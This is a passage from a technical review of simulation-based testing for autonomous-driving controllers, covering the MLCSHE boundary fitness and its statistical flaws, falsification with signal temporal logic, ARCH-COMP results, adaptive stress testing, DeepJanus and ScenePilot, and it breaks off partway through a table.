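| Closeness threshold, *t*_b | Fewest neighbours, if at least one is unsafe | Fewest neighbours, if all are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 17 (1 unsafe) | 10 |
| 0.15 | 21 (1 unsafe) | 13 |
| 0.10 | 35 (2 unsafe) | Cannot qualify |
| 0.05 | 165 (15 unsafe) | Cannot qualify |
| 0.03 | 475 (46 unsafe) | Cannot qualify |
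| 0.01 | More than 4,200 | Cannot qualify |

Sharifi reports that no method found any boundary pairs at a threshold of 0.01, and explains that 1,300 simulations were too few to narrow the intervals enough. The formula shows that no method could have succeeded, because even if all 1,300 simulations had fallen in one neighbourhood with the ideal number of unsafe results, the best fitness would have been about 0.018.

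At a threshold of 0.03, a pair would need more than a third of the simulation budget to be spent in its neighbourhood. MLCSHE found no such pairs, though a standard genetic algorithm, which concentrates more on one area, found a few. A strict threshold therefore favours searches that keep testing the same place, which conflicts with the aim of covering as much of the boundary as possible. Results at different budgets are also hard to compare, because the same pair can cross the threshold once the search has run more simulations around it.

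### Safe pairs that count as boundary

The last column of the table points to a more serious problem. A neighbourhood with no unsafe pairs should be a poor candidate for the boundary, but at the looser thresholds it needs fewer neighbours to qualify than a neighbourhood that contains an unsafe pair.

This happens because the formula divides distances on both sides of the target by 0.9. With *p*_th at 0.1, the true share can be as much as 0.9 above the target but at most 0.1 below it. If all the neighbours are unsafe, the upper end of the interval is 1 and the fitness is 1, the worst possible value. If all the neighbours are safe, the lower end is 0, which is only 0.1 from the target. From 16 neighbours onwards, the lower end is farther from the target than the upper end, so the fitness stays at 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, however many more safe neighbours the search adds.

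Pairs from deep inside the safe region can therefore pass as boundary pairs at thresholds of 0.15 and 0.20, but not at 0.10. When pairs had to be more than 0.1 apart, MLCSHE returned an average of 167 at a threshold of 0.10 and 315 at 0.20. Some of the extra pairs may have a few unsafe neighbours and lie fairly close to the boundary, while others may have none. The totals don't show how many of each there are, so the results at 0.10 and below are better evidence that the search found a boundary.

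The same flaw can affect the search as it runs. With fewer than 25 neighbours, a pair surrounded only by safe results always scores better than one with as many neighbours but at least one unsafe result. A safe pair with no other neighbours scores 0.77, and an unsafe one scores 1. Selection therefore favours safe scenarios in sparsely tested areas.

Even with 100 neighbours, a result much closer to the 10% target can receive a worse fitness. If 13 neighbours are unsafe, the fitness is 0.12, which is worse than the 0.11 for none. Ten unsafe neighbours give a better fitness, 0.08. The fitness therefore pushes the search out of the unsafe core much more strongly than out of the safe interior.

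A stricter safety standard makes the problem worse. With *p*_th at 0.05, the lowest fitness for an all-safe neighbourhood falls to about 0.053, so 23 safe neighbours are enough for a pair to pass even at a closeness threshold of 0.10. An engineer who lowers *p*_th for safety would need a stricter closeness threshold and many more simulations to keep safe interior pairs out.

One remedy is to divide distances below the target by *p*_th and distances above it by 1 − *p*_th. An all-safe neighbourhood would then score 1, the same as an all-unsafe one. Other pairs would also score worse. The pair with ten unsafe neighbours out of 100 would go from 0.08 to 0.45, so the closeness threshold would need to be looser. A simpler remedy would be to keep the formula and require each returned pair to have some unsafe neighbours, which MLCSHE could check using the labels it already stores.

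An earlier version of the paper gave *p*_th as 0.9, but the later version and Sharifi's thesis give 0.1. Both versions report the same results for the settings they share. Swapping the safe and unsafe labels and replacing 0.1 with 0.9 leaves the formula's scores unchanged, so the earlier figure may have been the share of safe pairs. If the experiments did use an unsafe share of 0.9, the error would be reversed, and pairs surrounded entirely by violations could pass as boundary pairs.

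### Neighbours are not a random sample

The Wilson interval assumes that each neighbour is an independent random draw. Sharifi and colleagues state this assumption, but their search doesn't satisfy it.

One reason is that the search breeds new pairs from those with good scores, so its simulations bunch together. Suppose half of a neighbourhood is entirely safe and 20% of the other half is unsafe, which makes the true unsafe share 10%. If nine-tenths of the simulations fall in the safe half, the estimated share will be about 2%. Running more simulations in the same proportions will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

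Neighbours also share scenarios and behaviours, because MLCSHE uses each scenario and each behaviour in several pairs. For example, 100 neighbours might be made up of ten scenarios with ten behaviours each. If the car always breaks the rule in one scenario and never does in the other nine, the formula counts ten unsafe results out of 100 and gives a fitness of 0.08. But the behaviours made no difference, so there are only ten independent observations, one of them unsafe. With those counts, the same formula gives 0.34, which is too high to pass at any threshold in the table.

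Finally, MLCSHE scores more than a thousand pairs and returns those that seem closest to the target, some of which will seem close by luck. A 95% interval has its stated reliability for a pair chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because its interval looked good.

Engineers could test how much these problems matter by running new, randomly chosen simulations around some of the returned pairs. Testing 20 pairs with 35 new neighbours each would take 700 simulations, or about 29 hours running two at a time. If the share of unsafe neighbours stayed near 10%, they could trust the fitness more.

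The share counts combinations of settings, which real driving doesn't produce equally often, so even a perfectly random sample would not give the probability of an accident on the road. For example, three of the seven weather presets in Sharifi's description of the scenarios are kinds of rain, although many places are dry most of the time. Many of the possible detector outputs may never occur with a real detector. A *p*_th of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that one drive in ten would break the rule.

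### What counts as a neighbour

The neighbourhood also depends on the distance measure, in which the categorical settings together count for half and the numerical settings together count for the other half. Sharifi and colleagues chose this measure partly because it is quick to compute, and the search has to compare many pairs. But it treats all categorical changes alike, so a change from clear weather to hard rain counts the same as one from clear to cloudy, though hard rain is likely to affect the camera much more.

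A categorical setting also has far more weight than a numerical one. Suppose five of the 29 settings are categorical: the road curve, the weather, the time of day and the labels of the two objects. Changing one of these moves a pair by 0.1, while moving one of the 24 numerical settings across its entire range moves the pair by only about 0.02. Changing the weather from clear to cloudy therefore counts almost as much as moving five numerical settings from one extreme to the other.

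The paper's text doesn't give the radius, but its results imply that it is larger than 0.1. At a closeness threshold of 0.10, MLCSHE returned an average of 57.5 pairs that were all more than 0.2 apart. According to the formula, each needs at least 35 neighbours. If the radius were 0.1 or less, no simulated pair could be a neighbour of two of them, so together they would need about 2,000 simulations. The search ran only about 1,300.

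With the assumed five categories, such a radius lets four numerical settings vary across their whole range if everything else stays the same. One of these settings is the time at which the detector first reports an object, so a pair in which it reports the stationary vehicle at once would be a neighbour of a pair in which it does so only at the end of the simulation. Pairs with delays of 0.7 s and 2 s would have almost identical neighbourhoods and therefore almost the same fitness, although the car stops in time with the shorter delay and crashes at full speed with the longer one.

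At that scale, the fitness can identify broad areas where roughly one pair in ten fails, but not the 0.8 s limit that a monitor needs in this scenario. A smaller radius would give a sharper boundary, but each pair would still need at least 35 neighbours to pass at a threshold of 0.10, so the same 1,300 simulations would cover much less of the boundary.

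## Searching for failures of a fixed controller

MLCSHE's boundary is an estimate, and parts of it may depend on outputs that no real detector produces. Falsification avoids both problems by keeping the real detector in the controller and searching for a scenario in which the simulated car breaks its rule by coming within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front. Any such failure comes from the software that will run on the road. Engineers can act on a single failure without knowing where the boundary lies.

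In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planning module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They extracted from its code the 80 transitions it can make between driving situations, such as from following a lane to stopping at a traffic light. They combined these with manoeuvres by other vehicles and searched for runs in which the car crashed, got stuck or failed to complete its route. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they reduced by hand to 156 distinct cases and then to 15 root causes. They patched four of the causes, which removed the resulting failures with no apparent side effects.

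No boundary search has produced a result as direct as a repaired planner. But a falsifier that finds no failures doesn't show that the system is safe, and retraining the detector can make the falsifier's findings out of date.

### A requirement as a signed margin

A falsifier needs a score that shows how close a safe run came to a violation. It usually gets one from signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. In this language, the car's rule is

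φ = G_[0,T] (*d*(*t*) ≥ 1.5)

where *d* is the gap in metres and G means "at every moment from 0 to T". The robustness of the rule is its signed margin, which for this formula is the smallest value of *d*(*t*) − 1.5 during the run. A positive margin means that the car kept to the rule, and a negative one means that it broke it. Here are two short invented runs, the second with slightly harder braking by the vehicle in front:

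| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in run 1 (m) | 12.0 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Gap minus 1.5 m | 10.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | **0.4** | 1.1 |
| Gap in run 2 (m) | 12.0 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Gap minus 1.5 m | 10.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 | **−0.3** | 0.3 |

The robustness is 0.4 for the first run and −0.3 for the second.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) shows how to compute the robustness of longer formulas. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over a period, and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose a second rule requires that whenever the gap falls below 3 m, the car restores it to 3 m within 2 s. In run 1 the gap is 2.3 m at 3 s and reaches only 2.6 m in the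 next 2 s, so the robustness of this rule is −0.4 and the run violates it, although it satisfies the first rule.

To search for a violation, the falsifier represents each scenario as a list of numbers, such as the speed of the vehicle in front at several moments. It simulates a scenario, calculates its robustness and passes that value to an optimiser, which chooses the next scenario. Simulated annealing, for example, makes small random changes, keeping those that lower the robustness and occasionally one that raises it, which helps it escape local minima. The search normally stops as soon as the robustness falls below zero. MLCSHE keeps only the safe or unsafe label instead of the robustness value.

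### What falsification tools could do in 2026

Developers of these tools compare them every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition on standard models of vehicles and other machines. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, slightly more than MLCSHE's 1,300.

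Random sampling did surprisingly well. With the standard input format, it found a violation in all ten attempts for 15 of the 24 requirements on the established models, but it never found one for five others. One of these five requires a car with an automatic transmission to stay below 120 mph for 20 seconds, and none of 15,000 random simulations violated it.

GLLMPro, a new tool that uses a large language model to propose inputs, found a violation of the 120 mph rule with its first simulation in all ten attempts. The prompts kept the original signal names, such as "throttle" and "brake", from which the way to make a car go fast can easily be inferred. Another tool, ATheNA, used the same idea in its score, which rewarded high throttle and low braking, but its optimiser never found a violation. But on a requirement about the gaps in a line of five cars, GLLMPro failed in three of its ten attempts,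 while random sampling found a violation every time, after an average of 37 simulations.

CRLFal, another new tool, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward at each step reflects how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. CRLFal found violations of all ten transmission requirements in every attempt, using at most 53 simulations on average for each requirement, although it has no reported results for several other models. No tool that tried found a violation of one requirement on the pressure in a steam condenser with a neural-network controller.

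The margin can misdirect a search when a requirement combines different units. Another transmission rule requires the car to stay below 35 mph for the first four seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. To break the rule, the car has to go fast at low revs. The rule holds if either the engine exceeds its limit or the car stays within its own, so the overall margin is the larger of the engine and speed margins. If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car at 30 mph, the margins are 400 and 5, and the score is 400. Raising the car's speed to 34 mph leaves the score at 400, so the optimiser gets no sign of progress. ForeSee, one of the competing tools, avoids this problem by working on parts of the formula separately. It broke this rule after an average of 108 simulations, compared with 157 for random sampling.

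Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner, partly because some teams tuned their tools for each requirement and others attempted only some of the requirements. In *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge*, Formica, Lawford and Menghi (2025) inferred from earlier experiments that guidance helps mainly when failures are hard to find, and the competition results fit this pattern. The competition measures only how quickly a tool finds its first violation, so a tool could score perfectly by finding the same failure ten times.

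### Looking for the most likely failure

A search for the lowest margin may find a violation that requires an extremely unlikely coincidence. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely path to failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision avoidance system. The method needs a probability model of the disturbances, which describes, for example, how often other drivers brake hard or how large the sensor errors usually are.

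At each time step, a reinforcement learner chooses the next disturbance *x*_t given the current state *s*_t. The aim is to maximise

Σ_t log *p*(*x*_t | *s*_t)

over paths that end in a failure. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so the failing path with the highest total is also the most probable one. A path that ends safely receives a large penalty, which typically grows with its distance from failure so that the learner has something to follow.

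Suppose the vehicle in front brakes hard with probability 0.01 and normally with probability 0.2, and the detector misses it in any one frame with probability 0.1. If hard braking and three misses in a row cause a violation, that path has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1³, or one in 100,000. If normal braking causes a violation only after six misses in a row, that path has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1⁶, or one in five million. Adaptive stress testing would rank the first path higher, even if the second ended in a worse crash.

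The accuracy of the answer depends on the probability model. This example treats misses as independent, but successive frames look alike, so a detector that misses a vehicle once is likely to miss it again. The path with six misses could therefore be far more common than calculated. MLCSHE doesn't need a probability model because its search doesn't take into account how likely a sequence of outputs is.

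### Idealised and worst-case components

A failure of the whole controller doesn't show whether the learned component was responsible. Dreossi and colleagues isolated the component's contribution by replacing the component with two artificial versions, one always right and one always wrong. Among falsification methods, this comes closest to choosing the component's outputs directly, as MLCSHE does.

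Scenarios that are safe with the perfect component and unsafe with the always-wrong one form what they call the region of uncertainty. If *U*⁺ is the set of scenarios that are safe with the perfect component, and *U*⁻ is the set that are safe with the always-wrong one, the region is

*U*_rou = *U*⁺ \ *U*⁻

that is, everything in *U*⁺ that is not also in *U*⁻. Three scenarios for the car at 50 km/h illustrate the sorting:

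| Scenario | Perfect detector | Detector that never reports the vehicle | In the region of uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 100 m ahead at the same speed | Safe | Safe | No |
| Stationary vehicle 25 m ahead | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Stationary lorry 5 m ahead | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |

The method then studies the real component only on inputs from that region, which takes little compute because the car is not simulated. It tests any errors it finds in the full system to see whether they cause a violation.

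Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to an emergency braking system approaching a stationary car. Radar measured distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relied on a camera and an image classifier to put it into warning mode. The scenarios covered speeds up to 40 mph and distances up to 60 m. There were far too many possible camera images to search, so they used a picture of a desert road and varied only the other car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness.

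They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 pictures spread evenly over these three settings. From the results they built a simple map of where each classifier failed. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, which suggested a gap in its training data. They then tried some of these errors in the full system:

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Robustness with the car misclassified |
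|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 |

All six cases were in the region of uncertainty, but only the first three ended in a collision. At 25 mph, an extra 5 m of distance made the error harmless. Moving the other car to the side of the picture, where AlexNet recognised it, also prevented the collision in the second case and raised the robustness to 9.09. The margin here is the smallest distance between the cars, not a measure of how severe the crash was. A value of −24.60 apparently means that the simulated car passed through the obstacle and continued for almost 25 m.

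Inception-v3 made an isolated error on a car less than 5 m away. The error would have looked alarming in a test of the classifier alone, but it had no effect here because the braking system did not use the camera at that range.

AlexNet and Inception-v3 are long outdated, and the braking model was much simpler than a full driving system. Seshia's group later included searches over simplified image settings in VerifAI, an open-source toolkit from 2019, and more recent falsifiers such as SafePlanner run complete driving software. But comparing a perfect component with an always-wrong one doesn't depend on the classifier, and it could help MLCSHE too. Simulating each scenario once with each component would identify many of the scenarios in which the detector makes no difference, such as the lorry 5 m ahead. A search tries roughly 200 scenarios, so this would take about 400 simulations, nearly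 a third of the budget, and would be worthwhile only if the detector made no difference in many of them.

The sorting assumes that the always-wrong component is the worst one. That is reasonable for a classifier that answers yes or no and triggers a warning, but an object detector can be wrong in many ways. One that never reports a vehicle might leave the car driving steadily in its lane, while one that reports it in the wrong place could make the car swerve into traffic. A scenario could be safe with both artificial detectors but dangerous with a real one. MLCSHE searches among possible outputs, so its users don't have to decide in advance which are worst. It can also try outputs between the two extremes, such as a detection that is 0.8 s late.

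### Does a search for the worst cases find the others?

A falsifier could keep running after its first violation and collect every failure it finds. These failures would show the extent of the unsafe region only if they were spread throughout it rather than clustered around a few extreme cases.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, studied searches with several objectives. In their main example, an automated parking system meets a pedestrian, and the two objectives are a small distance to the pedestrian and a high speed at the closest moment. A Pareto search keeps a test only if no other test is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. On a plot of distance against speed, the failures fill an area, but the tests the search keeps lie along a line at the edge of that area. With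 *m* objectives, the failures can fill an *m*-dimensional region, while the kept tests form a set of at most *m* − 1 dimensions. A search that minimises a single margin is even less likely to spread out, since its target may be a single point.

The argument concerns where such a search ends up, and it may find other failures on the way. Sorokin and colleagues therefore counted every failure from the whole run. To measure coverage, they first tested a regular grid of scenarios and kept the failures as a reference set *Z*. They then calculated the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure in the set *A* that the search had found:

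CID(*A*, *Z*) = (1/|*Z*|) Σ_{*z*∈*Z*} min_{*x*∈*A*} ‖*z* − *x*‖

A lower value means better coverage. In the paper's example with two separate unsafe areas, a set of failures scores 0.237 if it covers one area thoroughly but misses the other, and 0.084 if it is well spread over both.

The parking scenario had only three settings: the speed of the car, the speed of the pedestrian and the moment the pedestrian started walking. The grid still took 15,625 simulations and about 43 hours. Each search had 2,000 simulations and ran ten times. In a second experiment, the searches altered handwritten digits to make a classifier mislabel them, with 1,000 tests each. Both experiments used three definitions of failure, from loose to strict.

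NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for Pareto search, never covered the failures better than random sampling, and it did worse on the digits under all three definitions. OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidates through the search space, also did no better than random sampling. Sorokin and colleagues then added two features to NSGA-II from DeepJanus, a boundary-tracing tool: a reward for distance from earlier tests and new random candidates. These roughly halved NSGA-II's average shortfall, but it still did not outperform random sampling.

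This doesn't make random sampling the best way to map an unsafe region in general. With only three settings, 2,000 random tests fill the space fairly densely, and failures were common enough for random sampling to find them. In the 120 mph example from ARCH-COMP, random sampling found no failures, so it covered none of the unsafe region. The grid needed for this measurement would also be impractical with MLCSHE's 29 dimensions.

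A later paper, *TESTNAV* (2026), supports Pareto search for a different target. It looks for combinations of input disturbances that harm a model's performance a lot while changing the input little. On one problem with a broad set of best trade-offs, its Pareto search recovered them more efficiently than random sampling, scoring 0.704 against 0.510 on a scale up to 1. This is expected from the theory, since Pareto search is designed to find the best trade-offs, but those trade-offs are only the edge of the failures.

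In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the search from clustering in a few places. Their method, PToP, chooses where 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians start in a CARLA scenario. It first picks a random arrangement that is as different as possible from those already tested. A small model trained on earlier runs then predicts which starting positions are dangerous. PToP moves several road users towards higher predicted danger while a repelling force keeps them apart. Once the simulation starts, a separate program steers the road users to provoke a violation.

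Liang and colleagues tested Apollo on four CARLA maps, with 400 runs per map and four repetitions. Their experiments let us compare three ways to choose the starting positions, with the same kind of program steering the road users afterwards. Map coverage is the share of the map's possible starting points that nearby road users occupied in runs with violations.

| Map | Violations: random | Violations: genetic | Violations: PToP | Map coverage: random | Map coverage: genetic | Map coverage: PToP |
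|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, small town | 21.0% | 20.7% | 23.1% | 25.3% | 25.5% | 31.2% |
| Town 4, motorway | 15.2% | 14.4% | 18.3% | 15.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% |
| Town 7, rural | 26.1% | 27.3% | 30.1% | 75.2% | 59.2% | 79.7% |
| Town 10, city | 17.1% | 18.5% | 19.8% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The genetic algorithm did barely better than random starting positions. On the rural map it found slightly more violations but covered much less of the map, as you would expect if it kept returning to the same places. PToP had the highest figures in every row, so a search for dangerous situations can still spread out if it is explicitly designed to.

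The size of PToP's advantage is less certain. In Town 1 and Town 7, PToP had a higher violation rate than random starting positions, but with only four repetitions the difference was not statistically significant. The violations also include crossing a solid line, running a red light and standing still for more than 15 seconds, so they are not all dangerous in the same way. Map coverage shows where violations occurred, but measuring what share of the unsafe region the search missed would require a reference set.

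Even a well-spread collection of failures doesn't show where the unsafe region ends, because it leaves out the nearby scenarios in which the same controller passes.

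## Tracing the boundary of one given controller

A failure is easier to interpret alongside a nearly identical scenario that the same controller passes. Suppose a lane-keeping car runs off the road on a sharp bend. The bend may be ordinary, or too sharp for any car at that speed. If the car can take a slightly gentler bend, engineers know its limit and can check whether real roads are that sharp.

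Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, called the set of such pairs a model's frontier and built DeepJanus, a tool to find it. One of their reasons was that ISO/PAS 21448, a standard on the safety of automated driving, requires developers to identify unsafe situations and either show that they are implausible or take countermeasures.

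### Why hold the model fixed?

MLCSHE's boundary still applies after the model is retrained, but it doesn't show how good the current model is. A frontier does show this, and like falsification, it uses only outputs that the model actually gave.

Engineers can also compare the frontiers of two models. Two steering networks may have the same average error even though one leaves the lane only on unrealistically sharp hairpins and the other does so on ordinary country roads.

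Retraining the controller makes its frontier out of date. This is a serious drawback for a safety monitor, but it matters less to a developer who is choosing between the old and new versions and wants to know how the boundary has moved. The developer still has to run a new search for every version, though replacing some of the simulations with a fast statistical model would reduce the computation.

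### How DeepJanus evolves pairs

DeepJanus describes each input with a few control points. A road, for example, is a smooth curve through ten points. Moving one point slightly gives a slightly different road, and the tool rejects any road that crosses itself or leaves a fixed square.

The search starts from roads on which the car stays in its lane, and pairs each road with a slightly altered copy. In every generation, it selects promising pairs, moves a control point in one road of each pair, and simulates the car on the new road. Two fitness functions then score each pair.

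One function measures how close the pair is to the frontier. Let *e*(*m*) be the smallest margin between the car and the edge of its lane on road *m*, which is negative if the car leaves the lane. For a pair with roads *m*₁ and *m*₂, the score is

*f*₂ = *e*(*m*₁) · *e*(*m*₂) if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

Lower is better. Some invented margins show how it works:

| Pair | Margin on road 1 | Margin on road 2 | Score |
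|---|---|---|---|
| Car passes both easily | 1.2 m | 1.0 m | 1.20 |
| Car barely passes both | 0.4 m | 0.2 m | 0.08 |
| Car passes one and fails the other | 0.3 m | −0.1 m | −1 |
| Car fails both | −0.5 m | −0.8 m | 0.40 |

Two clear failures score badly, just as two easy passes do, so the function draws pairs towards the frontier from both sides.

The other function spreads the pairs out:

*f*₁ = spars(*x*, *A*) − *k* · dist(*m*₁, *m*₂)

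Higher values are better. The first term is the distance from pair *x* to the nearest pair in the archive *A*, and the second penalises differences between the pair's two roads. Riccio and Tonella added the first term after early trials in which the search got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier. They set *k* to 0.01 for roads, so spread counted far more than similarity.

The archive helps to keep the two members of a pair similar. DeepJanus adds a new frontier pair if it is far enough from every archived pair. Otherwise, it compares the new pair with its nearest neighbour in the archive and keeps whichever has the more similar members. NSGA-II, the Pareto search described earlier, chooses the parents. The tool also replaces some of the worst pairs with new ones, preferably generated from starting roads that have not yet led to the frontier. At the end, it returns the archive.

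With 12 pairs and 100 generations, a run on the driving task involved at least 1,200 new roads, close to MLCSHE's budget of 1,300 simulations.

### What the frontiers showed in 2020

Riccio and Tonella tested DeepJanus on two small models, a classifier of handwritten digits and a network that steered a car in the BeamNG simulator. They trained a good and a poor version of each, using about 30 kinds of road for the good steering network and a single wavy road for the poor one. They ran each search ten times.

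They then asked how many failures were on inputs the model ought to handle. A digit image qualified if a person could still read it correctly, and a road qualified if every bend met an American design guideline, which sets a minimum radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph.

| | Good version | Poor version |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images | 99.11% | 84.34% |
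| Misread frontier digits that people read correctly | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Failing frontier roads that met the guideline | 1 of 142 | 56 of 229 |
| Average distance of passing frontier roads from a straight road | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| Average distance of failing frontier roads from a straight road | 57.2 | 55.6 |

The guideline clearly separates the two steering networks. The good network failed on only one acceptable road, which met the limit by less than half a foot, while about a quarter of the poor network's failures were on acceptable roads. The result for the good digit model is less favourable, since people could still read most of the images it got wrong.

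The average distances are weaker evidence. Riccio and Tonella treat a larger frontier as a sign of a better model, but for failing roads the difference between the versions could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The comparison was also easy, because a network trained on only one road is bound to be worse. Developers more often choose between two versions of similar quality, which these experiments did not test.

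DeepJanus also needs someone to build a description of the inputs, which is practical for digits and roads but not for photographs. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator instead. Its tool, Mimicry, finds the class that the classifier ranks second and blends features of that class into the image until the classifier scores the two classes almost equally. On photographs of house numbers, DeepJanus drifted away from the intended boundary in 28% of cases, compared with 1% for Mimicry. But Mimicry tests a classifier by itself, so its results don't show whether an error would make a car crash.

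### Can a boundary pair lie in a safe region?

Sharifi and colleagues argue that a passing input and a failing one can be neighbours without being near the hazard boundary. For example, in a ten-by-ten grid of scenarios where adjacent squares are similar, the three columns on the right might be unsafe and all the other squares safe except one, in the fifth row and third column.

A search for pairs could return that lone unsafe square with one of its safe neighbours. But it is the only unsafe square in the block of 25 centred on it, so just 4% of the block is unsafe. If a region counts as unsafe when more than 10% of it fails, the pair lies well inside the safe region.

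The two kinds of boundary differ even beside the unsafe columns. A pair search places the boundary between columns 7 and 8, where passes turn into failures. The 10% boundary runs between columns 5 and 6, because five of the 25 squares in a block centred on column 6 are unsafe.

The lone square is still a failure, and the pair search can find it where a method based only on shares could miss it. That failure matters if cars will meet that scenario on the road, even if similar scenarios are safe. The pair also gives engineers a small change that turns a pass into a failure, which is a good place to start looking for the cause.

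This defence doesn't work if the failure was a fluke. In a simulator as variable as CARLA, a search that runs each scenario once will collect pairs whose outcomes differ only by chance. Engineers could rerun both members of each pair ten times, which would take 400 simulations for 20 pairs. They could also sample scenarios near each pair to find out whether the failure is isolated.

Sharifi and colleagues also object that a component's effect on safety appears only when the whole system runs. This objection applies to the digit classifier but not to the driving experiment, in which the network steered a simulated car.

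### Failures that a better driver would avoid

A frontier pair doesn't show whether a better controller would have passed both tests. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) checked this with an autopilot that has full knowledge of the track. Their tool, GenBo, keeps the track fixed and varies the car's starting position, direction and speed. It alters a pair of starting states step by step, then uses binary search to find where the steering network begins to fail. The autopilot then drives from the same states, and if it succeeds, its driving becomes new training data. Retrained networks completed up to three times as many test tracks on average as the originals.

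*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes solvability part of the search by looking for scenarios in which the driving system crashes even though the crash is physically avoidable. It uses reinforcement learning to train another vehicle to get in the tested car's way. Unlike DeepJanus, it does not pair each failure with a similar scenario that the system passes.

At every time step, ScenePilot calculates two numbers. The risk φ comes from a small network that learns to predict collisions. The feasibility score σ is meant to be negative when neither braking nor steering could prevent one. If π is the other vehicle's driving policy, the objective is

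max_π *J*_φ(π) subject to *J*_σ(π) ≥ ε

where *J*_φ and *J*_σ are the totals of the two numbers over a simulation, with later steps counting for less. The threshold ε sets how much physical room to spare the scenario must leave.

Many easy steps could mask a few impossible ones in a total, so the training also checks each step. If σ is below ε at the current or next step, the learner tries to restore feasibility. Otherwise it tries to raise the risk.

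Ruan and colleagues repeatedly raised ε from 0 to 0.35 during training. In the scenarios they report, the collision rate was 37.6% for thresholds up to 0.1, 10.7% between 0.2 and 0.3, and zero at 0.35. These rates roughly indicate how much room the driving system needed.

### How ScenePilot decides that a crash was avoidable

The feasibility score is based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas from the company Mobileye for safe distances between vehicles. Ruan and colleagues removed the allowance for reaction time and assumed that both vehicles brake as hard as they can. Suppose a car travels at speed *v*_r behind a vehicle moving at *v*_f, and their maximum decelerations are *a*_r and *a*_f. The shortest gap from which the car can avoid a collision by braking is

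*d* = max[ *v*_r²/2*a*_r − *v*_f²/2*a*_f , (*v*_r − *v*_f)²/2(*a*_r − *a*_f) ]

The first term compares the two stopping distances. The second covers the case where the vehicles touch while both are still moving, and it matters only if the car behind is faster and can brake harder.

ScenePilot sets the tested car's maximum deceleration at 3.0 m/s². For the car in the earlier example, which approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the formula gives

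*d* = 13.9² / (2 × 3.0) ≈ 32 m

If the vehicle is 25 m ahead, the car is 7 m short, or 22% of the required gap. The score combines this fraction, *g*_x, with the corresponding fraction for sideways clearance, *g*_y, which includes some credit for steering:

σ = 1 − √(*g*_x² + *g*_y²)

A stationary vehicle straight ahead leaves no sideways clearance and receives no steering credit, so *g*_y is at least 1. The score is then at most 1 − √(0.22² + 1²) = −0.02, so ScenePilot would classify the crash as unavoidable.

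But a car braking hard from 50 km/h stops in only about 12 m, a deceleration of 8 m/s². The setting of 3.0 m/s² may suit the controllers that Ruan and colleagues tested, but it is far below what a car can achieve on a dry road. ScenePilot therefore rejects some scenarios that a real car could survive. The crashes it does accept as avoidable probably were, though, because a car that brakes at 8 m/s² could wait 1.4 seconds before braking from 32 m away and still stop in time.

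### More crashes, and fewer after retraining

Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot on eight traffic situations from SafeBench, a set of CARLA scenarios. Averaged over three controllers, 89.3% of its scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the next best method. That is a gain of 6.2 percentage points, but it varied a lot between the controllers, which are named after the algorithms that trained them:

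| Controller | ChatScene | ScenePilot | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 82.5% | 94.6% | +12.1 |
| PPO | 81.1% | 88.5% | +7.4 |
| TD3 | 85.6% | 85.0% | −0.6 |

ScenePilot trained against the SAC controller and kept the ten most dangerous runs on each route, so SAC unsurprisingly shows the largest gain. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may favour failures specific to SAC.

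The three controllers are also very simple. They receive only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether a vehicle is in front. They therefore can't detect a car coming from the side.

Another test used 100 left turns across oncoming traffic and included more capable driving systems. TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, crashed in 16% of ScenePilot's scenarios and 4% of those from KING, an older method. For AIM-BEV, which receives privileged information from the simulator, the rates were 15% and 0%. Both of ScenePilot's rates are far below its headline rate of 89.3%.

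Ruan and colleagues then used the scenarios to retrain the SAC controller and tested it on routes it had not trained on. The table gives its collision rate before and after:

| Situation | Before | After training on ChatScene | After training on ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
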